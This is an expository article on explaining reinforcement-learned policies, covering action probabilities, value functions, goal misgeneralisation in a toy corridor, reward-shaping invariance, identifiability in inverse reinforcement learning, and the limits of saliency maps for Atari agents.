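# Explaining the decisions of reinforcement-learned policies: action probabilities, visualisation and counterfactual tests

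## What a policy is and what one might want explained

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program, or agent, acts in an environment and receives numerical rewards. Over many attempts, the training procedure makes an action more likely if it tended to lead to more reward. The result is a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each available action given what the agent observes. In most current work, that rule is a neural network. Researchers have trained policies this way for Go and Atari games, for simulated and real robots, and for language models that carry out tasks on a computer.

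Anyone with access to a policy can read its action probabilities, which are useful for predicting what the agent will do next but reveal little about why. Explainable reinforcement learning is the field that studies why agents act as they do. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, covers more than 250 papers and finds no consensus on how to classify them. Some of this disagreement probably arises because people use "why" to ask several different questions.

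### One small game

Hüyük and Doshi-Velez (2025), in *Strategically Linked Decisions in Long-Term Planning and Reinforcement Learning*, use a maze game simple enough to illustrate the basic vocabulary. The agent has to reach a target cell on a grid. It can move up, down, left or right, and it loses a fixed amount of reward with every step until it arrives. A long, winding path leads to the target. A much shorter path is blocked by a locked door, and the key lies slightly off the direct path.

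The state is the complete situation at one moment, including the agent's cell, the walls and whether the agent has the key. An observation is the part of the state that the agent receives. OpenAI's *Part 1*, a primer on the field's key concepts, warns that formulas often refer to the "state" where the agent has only an observation. The distinction matters for explanation because the agent cannot respond to a door it has never observed.

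The return is the sum of rewards from now on. Suppose each step gives a reward of −1, the winding path takes 20 steps, and the route via the key and the door takes 12. The returns are then −20 and −12. Most training methods give later rewards less weight, multiplying the reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, the returns become about −8.8 and −7.2, so the route via the key is still better, but by a smaller margin.

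A value function estimates the expected return. The value of a state assumes that the agent follows its policy from there. The value of an action assumes that the agent takes that one action, even if the policy would have chosen another, and follows the policy afterwards. For example, if the policy always goes for the key and the agent is at the fork where the two routes part, the value of the state is −12 without discounting. The value of taking a step down the winding path is −14, not −20, because the agent follows its policy again after that step, so it turns round and fetches the key.

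Many trained agents have two outputs, an actor and a critic. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates the value of the current state, which helps train the actor. Suppose that early in training the critic's estimate at the fork is −15. The agent happens to step towards the key, receives a reward of −1, and reaches a cell that the critic values at −11. The reward and the new cell's value add up to −12, which is 3 better than expected. The training procedure then raises the probability of that step at that fork and moves the critic's estimate for the fork from −15 towards −12.

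The critic has no part in choosing the action, so deleting its output after training would leave every action probability unchanged. A sharp drop in the critic's estimate when an enemy comes into view therefore does not show that the enemy influenced the actor's next move. That needs a separate check, even though the two outputs often share most of a network.

### From scores to probabilities

The last layer of a policy network produces one score per action. Scores can be any numbers, positive or negative, and a function called softmax turns them into probabilities. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total:

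π(a | s) = exp(score of a) / sum of exp(score) over all actions

Here π(a | s) is the usual notation for the probability of action a in state s. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, works an example with the scores 3.0, −1.0 and 0.1. Attached to three possible moves at the fork, the numbers come out like this:

| Move at the fork | Score | exp(score) | Probability |
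|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the key | 3.0 | 20.09 | 0.932 |
| Into a dead end | −1.0 | 0.37 | 0.017 |
| Down the winding path | 0.1 | 1.11 | 0.051 |

The probabilities depend only on the gaps between scores. Adding 5 to all three scores would leave every probability unchanged. The key scores 2.9 more than the winding path, which makes it about 18 times as likely.

It is also worth being clear about what 0.932 is a probability of. It is how often the agent would step towards the key if it stood at this fork many times. It is not the chance of reaching the target, and it is not a measure of how much better the key route is. A middling probability need not be a sign of indecision either: in poker the best available policy may bluff at a fixed rate. (For actions on a continuous scale, such as a force on a robot's joint, networks typically output an average and a spread instead, and the same cautions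 apply.)

### Four questions in one

The agent steps towards the key, and someone asks why. They may want to know any of four things.

A user may only want to know what the policy will do in a given state and in similar ones. This is a forecast rather than an explanation, but it is often what they need in practice. The action probabilities give it directly for any state one can feed to the network. To forecast a whole route, one has to run the policy many times and count how often it takes each route.

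One may want to know which inputs the policy's choice of action depends on. It could depend on the key and the door. But if the key was in the top right corner of every training maze, the choice might depend on the corner and not on the key at all.

Someone asking for an explanation may instead want to know what the agent is aiming at. It could be fetching the key to open the door, or it could be seeking keys for their own sake and opening the door only as a by-product. People in the field tend to talk in a way that skips this question. OpenAI notes that people commonly swap "policy" for "agent", as in "The policy is trying to maximize reward." Training did select the policy for its return, but whether the finished network's choices track the return, the target cell, the key or something else has to be investigated.

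Finally, they may want to know what computation produced the choice. The network might have memorised which move goes with this kind of fork, or it might work out something like a route. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, stresses that two models with identical behaviour can run very different computations, one robust and the other a brittle shortcut.

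Answering one of these questions does not answer the others, as a toy example from Hüyük and Doshi-Velez shows. Two planners each make two decisions, choosing A1 or A2 each time. For one planner, A2 initially gives a reward of only 0.5, compared with 1 for A1, but choosing it makes a reward of 2.5 available from a second A2. For the other, A2 gives 1.5 each time and A1 gives 1. Both planners choose A2 twice with probability 1, so their policies are identical. If the second A2 is removed, the planner that chose A2 for the later reward switches to A1 at the first decision, while the other still chooses A2.

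That test also suggests defining a reason as a feature, goal or predicted consequence that would change the choice if it were changed. Philosophers dispute whether this is all there is to having a reason, but one can check whether something is a reason in this sense.

### Why sequences are harder than pictures

Researchers first developed many explanation methods for classifiers, such as a network that labels photographs. A classifier gives each picture one label, which has no effect on the next picture, so an explanation can, in a sense, stop at which pixels mattered. Bekkemoen (2023), in *Explainable reinforcement learning (XRL)*, lists what is different for an agent. Rewards may come long after the actions that earned them, so learning has to take long-term consequences into account, and the situations the agent meets are no longer independent of one another. *Redefining Counterfactual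 Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) locates the causes of a decision in the agent's past or future as well as in its present input.

In the maze, for example, the first two moves of the best route are a detour towards the key. They are worthwhile only because the ninth decision takes the agent through the door. Hüyük and Doshi-Velez measure this connection with a strategic link score, which is the probability of the earlier decision minus the probability it would have if the later one were unavailable and the agent planned again from scratch. The detour disappeared when they blocked the door, but stayed when they ruled out an unrelated decision instead. A heat map of the screen at the first move could highlight both the key and the door without revealing this link, because the link is between two actions rather than between an action and a patch of the screen.

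The score compares two policies, one planned for the maze with the door and one planned again for the maze without it. But a trained network has fixed weights and may do no planning at all, so it may well keep walking to the key even when the door is bricked up.

This is because a future event cannot cause a present action, so the cause must be something else. One possibility is that the network predicts, at the moment of choice, that the key will open the door. Another is that steps towards keys came before good returns during training, so the training procedure strengthened them, without the network containing any prediction about doors. The two networks behave alike in mazes like the training ones. They behave differently under distribution shift, a difference between the situations met in training and those met later, such as a maze where the keys open nothing. Bekkemoen counts robustness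 to such shifts among the things people want from a deployed agent but cannot easily write into the quantity that training maximises, which is one argument for trying to explain policies.

### Three families of method

The easiest approach is to read the numbers that the agent already produces: its action probabilities and, where there is a critic, its value estimates. In very small problems this can explain a lot. *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* (2026) gives the simple case of agents that choose by looking up a table of action values, where a user can see why one action beats another by inspecting the table. Even there the explanation is limited, because the table shows a higher expected return for the step towards the key but has no entry connecting that return with the door.

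A second approach is to visualise states. The best-known kind of visualisation is the saliency map, a heat map over the input that marks the parts with the most effect on the network's output. Other tools plot the network's internal activity to show which situations it treats as similar. These pictures are useful for suggesting ideas, but they can mislead. Barez and colleagues cite findings that some saliency maps highlight features the model is insensitive to, and that different methods can give substantially different results for the same input.

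Counterfactual tests change one thing to see whether the agent's choice changes as a proposed explanation predicts. One can change the environment, for instance by bricking up a door before the agent plays. One can also change only the input, by painting over the door in the image but leaving the real door in place, which separates what the network responds to from what happens in the maze. Or one can change the network's activations, the internal values that pass from layer to layer, for instance by overwriting whatever encodes "has the key". Such tests come closest to the definition of a reason given above, but a doctored image or a forced activation may be unlike anything that arose in training, and the agent may then respond oddly only because the test is unusual.

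Before overwriting activations, a researcher has to find the right ones, usually with a linear probe, which is a simple classifier trained to read a chosen piece of information from a network's activations. For the maze, the researcher would run the agent many times, record one layer's activations at every step, and label each record by whether the agent had the key. If h is the list of activations, the probe computes W·h + b, with W and b learned from the labelled records, and uses the result to predict whether the agent had the key. High accuracy means that the layer contains the information, but Barez and colleagues stress that it doesn't show that the network uses it, since later layers may not use it. They recommend training the same probe on random labels as a control, because a probe that also does well on those is not good evidence of anything. To test whether the network uses the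 information, one can subtract from h the component along the probe's direction and see whether the agent's behaviour changes. A change suggests that the information mattered, but no change is inconclusive, because the network may also hold the information elsewhere.

In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried all of this on driving policies. They trained some policies to imitate recorded traffic and one by reinforcement learning, which covered 99% of the distance to its goals in simulation. When they removed other vehicles at random, the policies drove worse, even though an emptier road should be easier, so some of their good driving apparently depended on vehicles that should not have mattered. The researchers then used linear probes to predict where nearby vehicles would be one to four seconds later. The activations gave better forecasts than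 the raw input, but in near-collisions information about the dangerous vehicle appeared too late to be of much use. Finally, the researchers changed the activations to correct mistaken forecasts, and the car's planned path shifted towards a safer one. This is real evidence that the plan depends on the forecast, but the researchers used another probe to read the planned path from the activations, so they observed a change in the decoded plan and not in the steering.

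## Two policies in a corridor: what action probabilities show and what they leave open

A corridor has seven cells, numbered 1 to 7 from left to right. An agent starts in cell 1 and can step left or right, but stepping left in cell 1 leaves it there. A coin lies in one of the cells, and the episode ends when the agent reaches it. During training, the coin always lies in cell 7.

This training could produce either of two policies. Policy R steps right with probability 0.95, wherever the coin is. Policy C steps towards the coin with probability 0.95. Both take the opposite step with probability 0.05.

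In training, the agent chooses only in cells 1 to 6, with the coin to its right. A step towards the coin is then always a step right, so the two policies give the same probabilities in all six states. The likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a record of moves under C divided by its probability under R, shows which policy fits the record better. A record with n steps right and m steps left has probability 0.95^n × 0.05^m under either policy, so the ratio is 1 however long the record is. Anyone who thought R twice as plausible as C before seeing the record will still think so afterwards. Reading the probabilities directly from the network does not help either, because they are the same under both policies in these six states.

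The policies come apart when the coin moves to the agent's left:

| Coin | Agent | R steps left | C steps left | Likelihood ratio (C to R) after a step left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 7 | Cell 4 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1 |
| Cell 5 | Cell 4 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1 |
| Cell 2 | Cell 4 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 19 |

When the coin is in cell 2 and the agent is in cell 4, one step left is 0.95/0.05 = 19 times as likely under C as under R, and two steps left are 361 times as likely. A single step can still mislead, since R steps left one time in twenty. Reading the network's probability of "left" in this state avoids that risk, because a value of 0.95 rules out R. This probability could have been read earlier, but nobody had given the network this state.

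The main difficulty is therefore choosing the state. The agent and the coin can be placed in different cells in 42 ways, 6 of which occur in training. In 15 of the other 36, the coin is still to the agent's right, so the policies agree there too. A tester who put the coin in cell 5 and the agent in cell 2 would see the agent walk to a coin in an unfamiliar place, and might wrongly conclude that it was following the coin.

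Even the good test favours C only over R. A policy that steps towards anything gold-coloured would also go left, and telling it apart from C would require a corridor with a coin at one end and a gold key at the other. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) shows that the problem also occurs with a trained game-playing agent.

### What the probabilities are good for

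Action probabilities are still the best possible forecast of the agent's behaviour, and multiplying them gives the probability of a whole route. With the coin in cell 7, the chance that the agent walks straight there from cell 1 is 0.95 to the sixth power, or about 0.74. If we include routes with a slip or two, the chance that it arrives within eight moves is about 95%. In an environment that is itself random, we would also need the probabilities of what happens after each action. Someone deciding whether to use the agent in corridors like the training ones may need no further explanation.

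Action probabilities can also help people find the moments that matter. In *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018) observe that in most states it makes little difference what a robot does next. A car on an empty highway can drift slightly to one side without harm, but if a vehicle in front brakes hard, the car has to slow down immediately. They call a state critical if the robot's choice of action matters a great deal, and they propose two ways to find such states.

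One way uses the entropy of the policy, which measures how evenly it spreads its probability over the actions:

H = −(sum of p(a) × log p(a) over all actions)

With two actions and natural logarithms, the entropy is 0.69 for an even split, about 0.20 for probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, and 0 when one action is certain. A state counts as critical if its entropy falls below a chosen threshold. The other way to identify critical states uses action values, and counts a state as critical if the best action is worth much more than the average action.

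To see whether this helps people, the researchers trained two policies to steer a simulated car, one for 10,000 iterations and the other for 3,000. Their crash rates were close (one crash per 700 time steps and one per 640), but the less trained policy failed in a few simple traffic situations that the other had learned to handle. Sixty participants saw both policies. Some saw ten critical states for each policy, some saw random states, and some watched a one-minute drive. They then said how likely they would be to take control in various situations. Only the participants who had seen critical states said they were significantly more likely to take control from the worse policy. They also rated it as less trustworthy, but that difference was not significant.

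People learned something from a few well-chosen states that the crash rates had not shown. Huang and colleagues chose those states using action values rather than action probabilities. They found the value-based definition more reliable in practice, because a policy trained to keep its entropy high may do so by exploiting quirks of the environment.

Entropy does not single out any state in the corridor, because it is about 0.20 in every state for both policies. When the coin is in cell 2, R is as likely to walk away from it as C is to walk towards it.

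### When a probability measures a difference in value

There is one kind of training for which probabilities do measure what is at stake. In maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, the objective is the reward plus α times the policy's entropy, added up over every state the agent visits. The number α sets how much reward is worth giving up for a given amount of randomness. Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies*, give the policy that is exactly optimal for this objective:

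π(a | s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s)) / α)

Here Q is the value of the action and V is the value of the state, and both include future entropy as well as future reward. If one takes the logarithm for two actions in the same state and subtracts, V cancels:

log(p(a) / p(b)) = (Q(a) − Q(b)) / α

Suppose such a policy steps right with probability 0.95 and left with probability 0.05. The logarithm of 0.95/0.05 is 2.94, so if α is 0.5, the value of stepping right is 1.47 higher than that of stepping left. If α is 0.1, it is only 0.29 higher. We can still compare states without knowing α. In a state where the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01, the logarithm is 4.60, so the difference in value is about 1.6 times as large as in the first state.

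This is the best case for reading probabilities, and it is a good one, but a difference in value doesn't fully explain a choice. The 1.47 could come from the coin or from the right-hand end of the corridor, and we can't tell which from the number alone.

Some of the difference may not come from reward. For example, an agent might choose between two doors that lead to equal rewards, the first through a room with four equally good exits and the second through a room with one. The agent earns an entropy bonus for choosing at random among the four exits, which makes the first room worth α × log 4 more (without discounting). The optimal policy therefore takes the first door four times as often as the second, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, even though the rewards are equal.

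### Why an ordinary policy need not obey the formula

The formula describes the exact optimum of one objective, but much training either has no entropy term or uses it differently. In *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020) analysed problems small enough to store a separate score for each action in each state. They found that training approaches the softmax optimal policy described by the formula when the entropy term is included, and the policy with the highest return when it is not. If one action is best, the highest-return policy always chooses it, however small its advantage.

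A probability of 0.95 in a policy trained without the term may therefore only mean that training stopped before it reached 1. The simplest case has one state and two actions, an even split at the start, and very small training steps. If p is the probability of the better action, log(p/(1 − p)) grows at a rate of 2 × (difference in value) × p(1 − p). So p depends only on the difference in value multiplied by the training time, and it reaches 0.95 when that product is about 12.4. A difference of 1 takes 12.4 units of time and a difference of 0.1 takes 124, so the finished policy alone doesn't show whether the difference in value was large or the training was long.

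Developers often add an entropy bonus to the objective anyway, to keep the agent exploring. The tutorial *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual form, in which the developer sets the bonus's coefficient. A larger coefficient keeps the policy more spread out, while a smaller one lets it become nearly deterministic. Even with the bonus, the formula does not necessarily hold. Haarnoja and colleagues point out that some methods increase entropy only at the current step, whereas the full maximum-entropy objective also favours actions that lead to states with high entropy later.

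Training can also give an action a high probability when it is no better than the alternatives. Suppose an agent can pass a pillar on either side for the same positive return. The simplest training methods make an action more likely whenever a positive return follows it, so an agent that happens to go left a few times becomes more likely to go left again, and each further pass on the left reinforces the choice. It may end up going left 99% of the time. The tutorial describes a more harmful case, in which the policy settles on a few actions before it has explored enough and training keeps reinforcing them even though better ones exist.

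This also happens with language models, where the actions are the next pieces of text. *What Broke & Why* (2026) follows a search agent whose entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 training steps as it stopped exploring. That drop is a poor reason to conclude that its decisions had become more critical. Ordinary settings may also affect entropy, and the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) examines several, including the sampling temperature and the number of attempts per batch. A simple check on any claim about sharpness is to train again with another random seed or entropy coefficient. If the new policy is sharp in different states, the sharpness probably revealed little about the task.

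### Rewards that leave the policy unchanged

Now suppose that the policy is exactly optimal, so that habit and stopping time no longer matter. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer the reward an agent is pursuing from its behaviour. Even an optimal policy doesn't determine a unique reward, though much of this ambiguity is harmless.

The harmless part is easiest to see from reward shaping, the practice of adding extra rewards to guide learning. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied which extra rewards are safe to add. Give every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. Whenever the agent moves from s to s′, add this to its reward:

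F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a whole episode the additions almost entirely cancel. The first step contributes γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀). The second contributes γ times γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁), which removes the γΦ(s₁) and leaves a term in Φ(s₂) for the third step to remove. If the final state has potential 0, all that remains is −Φ(s₀), which depends on where the agent started and not on anything it did. Every action value in a state s therefore shifts by the same amount:

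Q_new(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

The best action and the differences between action values are unchanged, so a maximum-entropy policy keeps the same probabilities.

In the corridor, suppose each step has a reward of −1, there is no discounting, and a cell's potential is its number minus 7, so that cell 7 has potential 0. Adding the change in potential makes the reward −1 + 1 = 0 for a step right and −1 − 1 = −2 for a step left. Walking straight from cell 4 to the coin in cell 7 now gives a total of 0 instead of −3. Stepping left first and then walking to the coin gives −2 instead of −5. Both totals have risen by 3, so the straight walk is still better by 2.

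If the coin is in cell 2, the optimal policy for these new rewards still goes left to the coin. From cell 4, two steps left bring a total reward of −4, while one step right followed by three steps left brings −6. Walking to the right-hand end and staying there brings −1 per step forever. Yet anyone who looked at the rewards would probably say that they train the agent to go right, so even a list of rewards can give the wrong idea of what an agent will do.

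The cancellation only works if the agent loses on the way down what it gained on the way up. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of slides on the theorem, quotes Randløv and Alstrøm, who rewarded a simulated bicycle for driving towards a goal but did not punish it for driving away. It drove in circles around its starting point. The corridor agent would do much the same if it received 3 for every step right and lost nothing extra for a step left, since each step right and back would give it a net reward of 1.

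Exact probabilities do not remove the ambiguity either. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, assume a maximum-entropy agent and an observer who knows all its action probabilities, the value of α and how the environment works. They prove that the observer can pick any value v(s) for each state and find a reward that fits:

reward(s, a) = α log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ × (expected v of the next state)

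In the training corridor, the agent chooses between two actions in six cells, so a reward function consists of 12 numbers. The probabilities in each cell add up to 1, so the policy supplies only 6 independent numbers, and 6 of the reward's numbers remain free. If every v is set to 0, the reward that fits policy R is α log 0.95 for a step right and α log 0.05 for a step left. This reward is higher for the step the agent usually takes and does not depend on the coin. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this kind of result to continuous states and actions, where potential shaping again accounts for essentially all of the ambiguity in a fixed environment.

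### Goals that part in new situations

Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) note in *Calculus on MDPs* that potential shaping preserves the optimal policies however the environment works. There is little point in arguing over which of two rewards an agent is "really" pursuing if they differ only by potential shaping, because no experiment on its optimal behaviour could separate them. But if two rewards only happen to agree in the training environment, testing the agent in a different environment could separate them.

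The two cases can differ only in whether the bonus of 1 for moving one cell right and the penalty of 1 for moving one cell left are attached to the movements or to the buttons. While the buttons work normally, the best route is the same. If the buttons are swapped, so that "right" moves the agent left, the optimal agent still walks to the coin when the bonus is on movements, but when the bonus is on buttons it presses "right" forever at a cost of 0 and ends up against the left-hand wall.

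Amin and Singh (2016) name this distinction in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Representational unidentifiability covers changes such as measuring reward in cents instead of dollars, or adding the same amount in every state. (Adding a constant leaves the best behaviour unchanged in their setting, which has no end, but not in the corridor, where an agent that earned 1 per step would do well to avoid the coin that ends the episode.) Experimental unidentifiability means that two rewards fit the agent's behaviour so far but would lead to different behaviour elsewhere. R and C have this second problem if we take R to be pursuing the right-hand end and C the coin.

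Their own example is a maze in which the agent always takes the shortest route to a square x. The reward may come only from x, or the agent may also get a smaller reward from a square y on the way. A second maze shows that y is rewarding. A third shows how the rewards compare, because the agent goes to y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4 steps away.

If the experimenter can freely rebuild the environment, a few experiments are enough to infer the agent's rewards. The method first finds the states with the highest and lowest rewards by making the agent choose between pairs. It then offers the agent a choice between staying in some other state and taking a gamble between the best and the worst, and adjusts the odds until the agent is indifferent. Each round halves the uncertainty about many states at once, so the number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number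 of states. If the environment can't be freely rebuilt, the results can be poor. In simulated 10 × 10 mazes with a top reward of 10, the best method that used a single maze got the reward of at least one square wrong by more than 5 on average.

Cao and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for maximum-entropy agents. The same agent's policies in two sufficiently different environments, or under two discount factors, determine its reward up to a constant. The researchers want the actual reward, rather than just one that fits the agent's behaviour, because only that reward can be used to predict what the agent will do when the environment changes.

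This helps anyone who can run experiments, but it assumes that the agent behaves optimally for the same reward in every environment. An agent that plans afresh in each maze might come close to that, but a network with fixed weights may not. With the coin in cell 2, a trained network might step left with probability 0.6 merely because its training included nothing similar, and a method that assumes optimality would still infer a modest preference for coins.

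### When nobody knows how rational the agent is

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops the assumption that the agent is optimal, because it is about inferring what people want and people make systematic mistakes. It splits behaviour into a reward and a planner, where the planner is whatever turns the reward into a policy, including any biases. Observers see only the policy and have to infer both the reward and the planner.

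Their first result is that every reward is compatible with every policy. The one-line proof is to choose a planner that produces the observed policy whatever the reward is. They work with deterministic policies, so suppose C always steps towards the coin. At least three accounts then fit it perfectly. The agent may like the coin and plan well. It may hate the coin and reliably choose the worst plan for avoiding it. Or it may have no preferences and follow a fixed rule of stepping towards coins. Moving the coin does not distinguish these accounts, because all three predict the same step in every corridor.

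Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest account does not tell us which one is right. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Turning "likes the coin and plans well" into "hates the coin and plans perversely" only adds two minus signs, so the programs are almost equally long. The fixed rule does at least as well by this measure. Any program that describes a planner and a reward already contains enough to work out the policy, so a program that describes only the policy and a reward of zero can hardly be much longer. They conclude that one needs what they call normative assumptions, about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational, which observation alone cannot supply. People often agree when they judge each other's motives, so they presumably share such assumptions.

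The argument about minus signs seems hard to reject. It depends on the programming language, but only a contrived language would need much code to express a minus sign. Armstrong and Mindermann also claim that the sensible account of a human being is much more complex than the silly ones, but they give reasons for this rather than a proof.

In practice, researchers assume that the agent is partly rational. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) work out how wrong this assumption can be before the inferred reward is wrong too. They add that someone who only wants to imitate an agent can use any reward that helps, but someone who wants to understand its motives needs the right one. Langosco and colleagues also use a more modest test, checking only whether a goal predicts the agent's path better than a fixed rule does.

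Researchers can look inside a trained network, as they can't with a person. They might find that it has memorised a move for each of the 42 arrangements, or that it compares the coin's position with the agent's. Armstrong and Mindermann's result concerns only what follows from the policy, so it does not rule out learning more from the network's internals. Even then, the minus signs may remain a matter of interpretation, because maximising a quantity is the same as minimising its negative.

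Moving the coin can show that C's choice depends on where the coin is without settling whether C wants it. An agent that likes the coin and plans well and an agent that hates the coin and plans perversely both turn left when the coin moves to cell 2. The same test shows that the coin's position was never a reason for R's steps, even though R picked up the coin at the end of every training episode.

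## Atari heat maps: seeing where a policy is sensitive

The corridor had only 42 arrangements of agent and coin, so a tester could try them all. An Atari agent may receive an 80 × 80 pixel image of a ball, a paddle, a wall of bricks and a score, and nobody can try every possible image. A saliency map can narrow the search by showing which parts of the image may be worth changing.

### One map, step by step

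Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, trained agents with an actor and a critic on several Atari games. To make a map for one frame of Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, they proceeded like this:

1. Run the network on the frame and record the actor's scores, one per action, before softmax turns them into probabilities.
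2. Blur the frame around one point. The new frame is original × (1 − M) + blurred copy × M, where M is largest at the point and fades away over about ten pixels. If the ball is there, it becomes a smear, and the network has less information about where it is.
3. Run the network on the altered frame and record the scores again.
4. Take the difference in each action's score, square it, add up the squares and halve the total. The result is the saliency of that point.
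5. Repeat for every fifth pixel across and down, which makes 256 points, then enlarge the grid and lay it over the frame as a colour.

The critic has its own map, made the same way from its value estimate. Greydanus and colleagues coloured the actor's map blue and the critic's red, and the two maps often highlighted different parts of the screen.

Step 4 has a weakness, because probabilities depend only on the gaps between scores. Here are the three moves at the fork in the maze again, with two imaginary blurs:

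| | Key | Dead end | Winding path | Saliency | Probability of key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original picture | 3.0 | −1.0 | 0.1 | | 0.93 |
| Blur on the left | 1.0 | −3.0 | −1.9 | 6.00 | 0.93 |
| Blur on the right | 1.5 | −1.0 | 1.6 | 2.25 | 0.46 |

The blur on the left lowers every score by 2 and doesn't change what the agent does. The blur on the right gets the fainter colour, even though it makes the winding path the more likely choice.

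In *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, Huber, Limmer and André (2021) found a related problem in trained networks. They replaced the learned weights with random ones, starting with the output layer, which has the most direct effect on the action. A map that reflects what the network has learned should then change a lot, but maps made with the formula above changed little. When they counted only the change in the chosen action's output, the maps depended much more on the learned weights.

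### What the maps suggested

Greydanus and colleagues' Pong agent beat the game's built-in opponent over 95% of the time, often with a shot that the opponent could not return. While the agent lined up this shot, the map highlighted the agent's paddle and barely highlighted the ball. The researchers drew the surprising conclusion that the agent had overfitted to this one opponent and was exploiting the game's predictability with a precise series of moves. They may be right, but the agent had a memory and the method blurs only the current frame, so an agent that remembered the ball's path from earlier frames might produce much the same map.

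In one experiment, the researchers knew in advance what the maps should show. They added "hint pixels" to the top of the screen that encoded an expert's preferred move, and trained agents to predict that move. Control agents got random hints. Nobody could tell the two kinds of agent apart by watching them play, but the maps highlighted the hint pixels for the agents that had learned to rely on them. Of 31 students who watched a pair of Breakout agents, 35.5% picked the control agent as the more robust one from plain video, and 58.1% did after seeing the maps. *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (2026), which proposes a simulated Atari console with fully known workings as a test for explanation methods, points out that this was the only case in which the researchers verified the maps, and that they had planted the feature themselves.

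### Gradients, masked objects and attention

Blurring is one of several ways to make a heat map. Gradient methods calculate how fast the output would change if each pixel changed very slightly. They are quick and have a clear mathematical meaning, but Greydanus and colleagues found the pictures hard to interpret. The change that affects the output most is often a speckled pattern that doesn't look like anything in the game.

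Object methods use template matching to find whole objects, such as an enemy, then paint over each one with the background colour and measure how much the action values change. Attention methods build the map into the agent, which learns to weight some regions of the picture more than others. These weights are part of the network's computation, but the agent has to learn them during training, so the method can't explain an agent already trained without them.

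### Choosing moments and mapping states

A heat map covers one frame, and a game has thousands. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, tackled the problem of which ones to show. They score the importance of a state as the value of its best action minus the value of its worst:

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

This resembles the critical states of Huang and colleagues, who compared the best action with the average one. The program plays 50 games and keeps five clips of 40 steps around the most important states, with a gap between clips. A second version also compares each new state with the most similar one already in the summary, so that the five clips don't all show the same kind of escape.

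Amir and Amir trained three Pac-Man agents for 200, 400 and 2,000 games. They showed 40 people summaries of two agents at a time and asked which agent should play for them. The odds of picking the better agent were about 2.4 times as high with these clips as with random ones, and 12 times as high as with clips from the start of play. The opening clips misled people, perhaps because the best agent took more risks early on. In a second study with 48 people, the more varied clips helped further with the pair of agents that was hardest to compare.

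The clips show people what the agent does at important moments, but not what its choice depends on. The measure also relies on the agent's own value estimates, so a poorly trained agent may overlook situations that a person would want to see. People's confidence did not always match their accuracy. The method is still in use, and *From Actions to Words* (2025) takes it as the baseline for its written summaries of policies.

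In *Graying the black box*, Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016) mapped the network's internal activity instead. They recorded the 512 activations of the last hidden layer in each of 120,000 game states, then used t-SNE to place the states on a flat map so that those with similar activations lie close together. They coloured the points by features such as the player's position or the number of lives left, and clicked on points to see the corresponding game frames. They interpreted clusters with clear entrances and exits as skills that the agent starts and finishes.

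These maps are a good way to find situations that the network treats alike, but the labels come from people. If the states in one cluster have both a high score and few bricks left, colouring by either will make the cluster look meaningful, and the map can't show which of them matters to the network.

### From a bright patch to a claim

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, examined how researchers used saliency maps of reinforcement-learned agents. They reviewed 90 papers that cited the main methods and found 46 claims about agents' behaviour in 11 of them. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of what the agent was doing, but only three of the 46 (7%) came with further experimental evidence. The eight claims from Greydanus and colleagues, including the one about the Pong shot, had no such evidence.

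Two of the three were by Annasamy and Sycara. Their maps suggested that a Ms Pac-Man agent had memorised positions, so they placed an extra pellet right beside a path it had followed in training. The agent ignored the pellet and carried on as before. A test like this takes little effort, and it could have counted against memorisation if the agent had gone for the pellet.

Some of the other claims would be hard to test at all. Zahavy and colleagues wrote of an agent in Seaquest, a submarine game, that it had mistaken a diver for an enemy. Atrey and colleagues ask what observation could show that a network had not "misunderstood" a diver. They propose a template that forces a claim to make a prediction:

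{things in the picture} are salient ⟹ the agent has learned {a representation}, resulting in {a behaviour}

A well-known claim about Breakout is that agents dig a tunnel through the bricks because a ball that gets behind the wall bounces around there and scores many points. In the template, salient bricks imply that the agent has learned to identify a partly complete tunnel and therefore moves the paddle to hit the ball towards it. If that is true, the agent should also aim for tunnels in other places.

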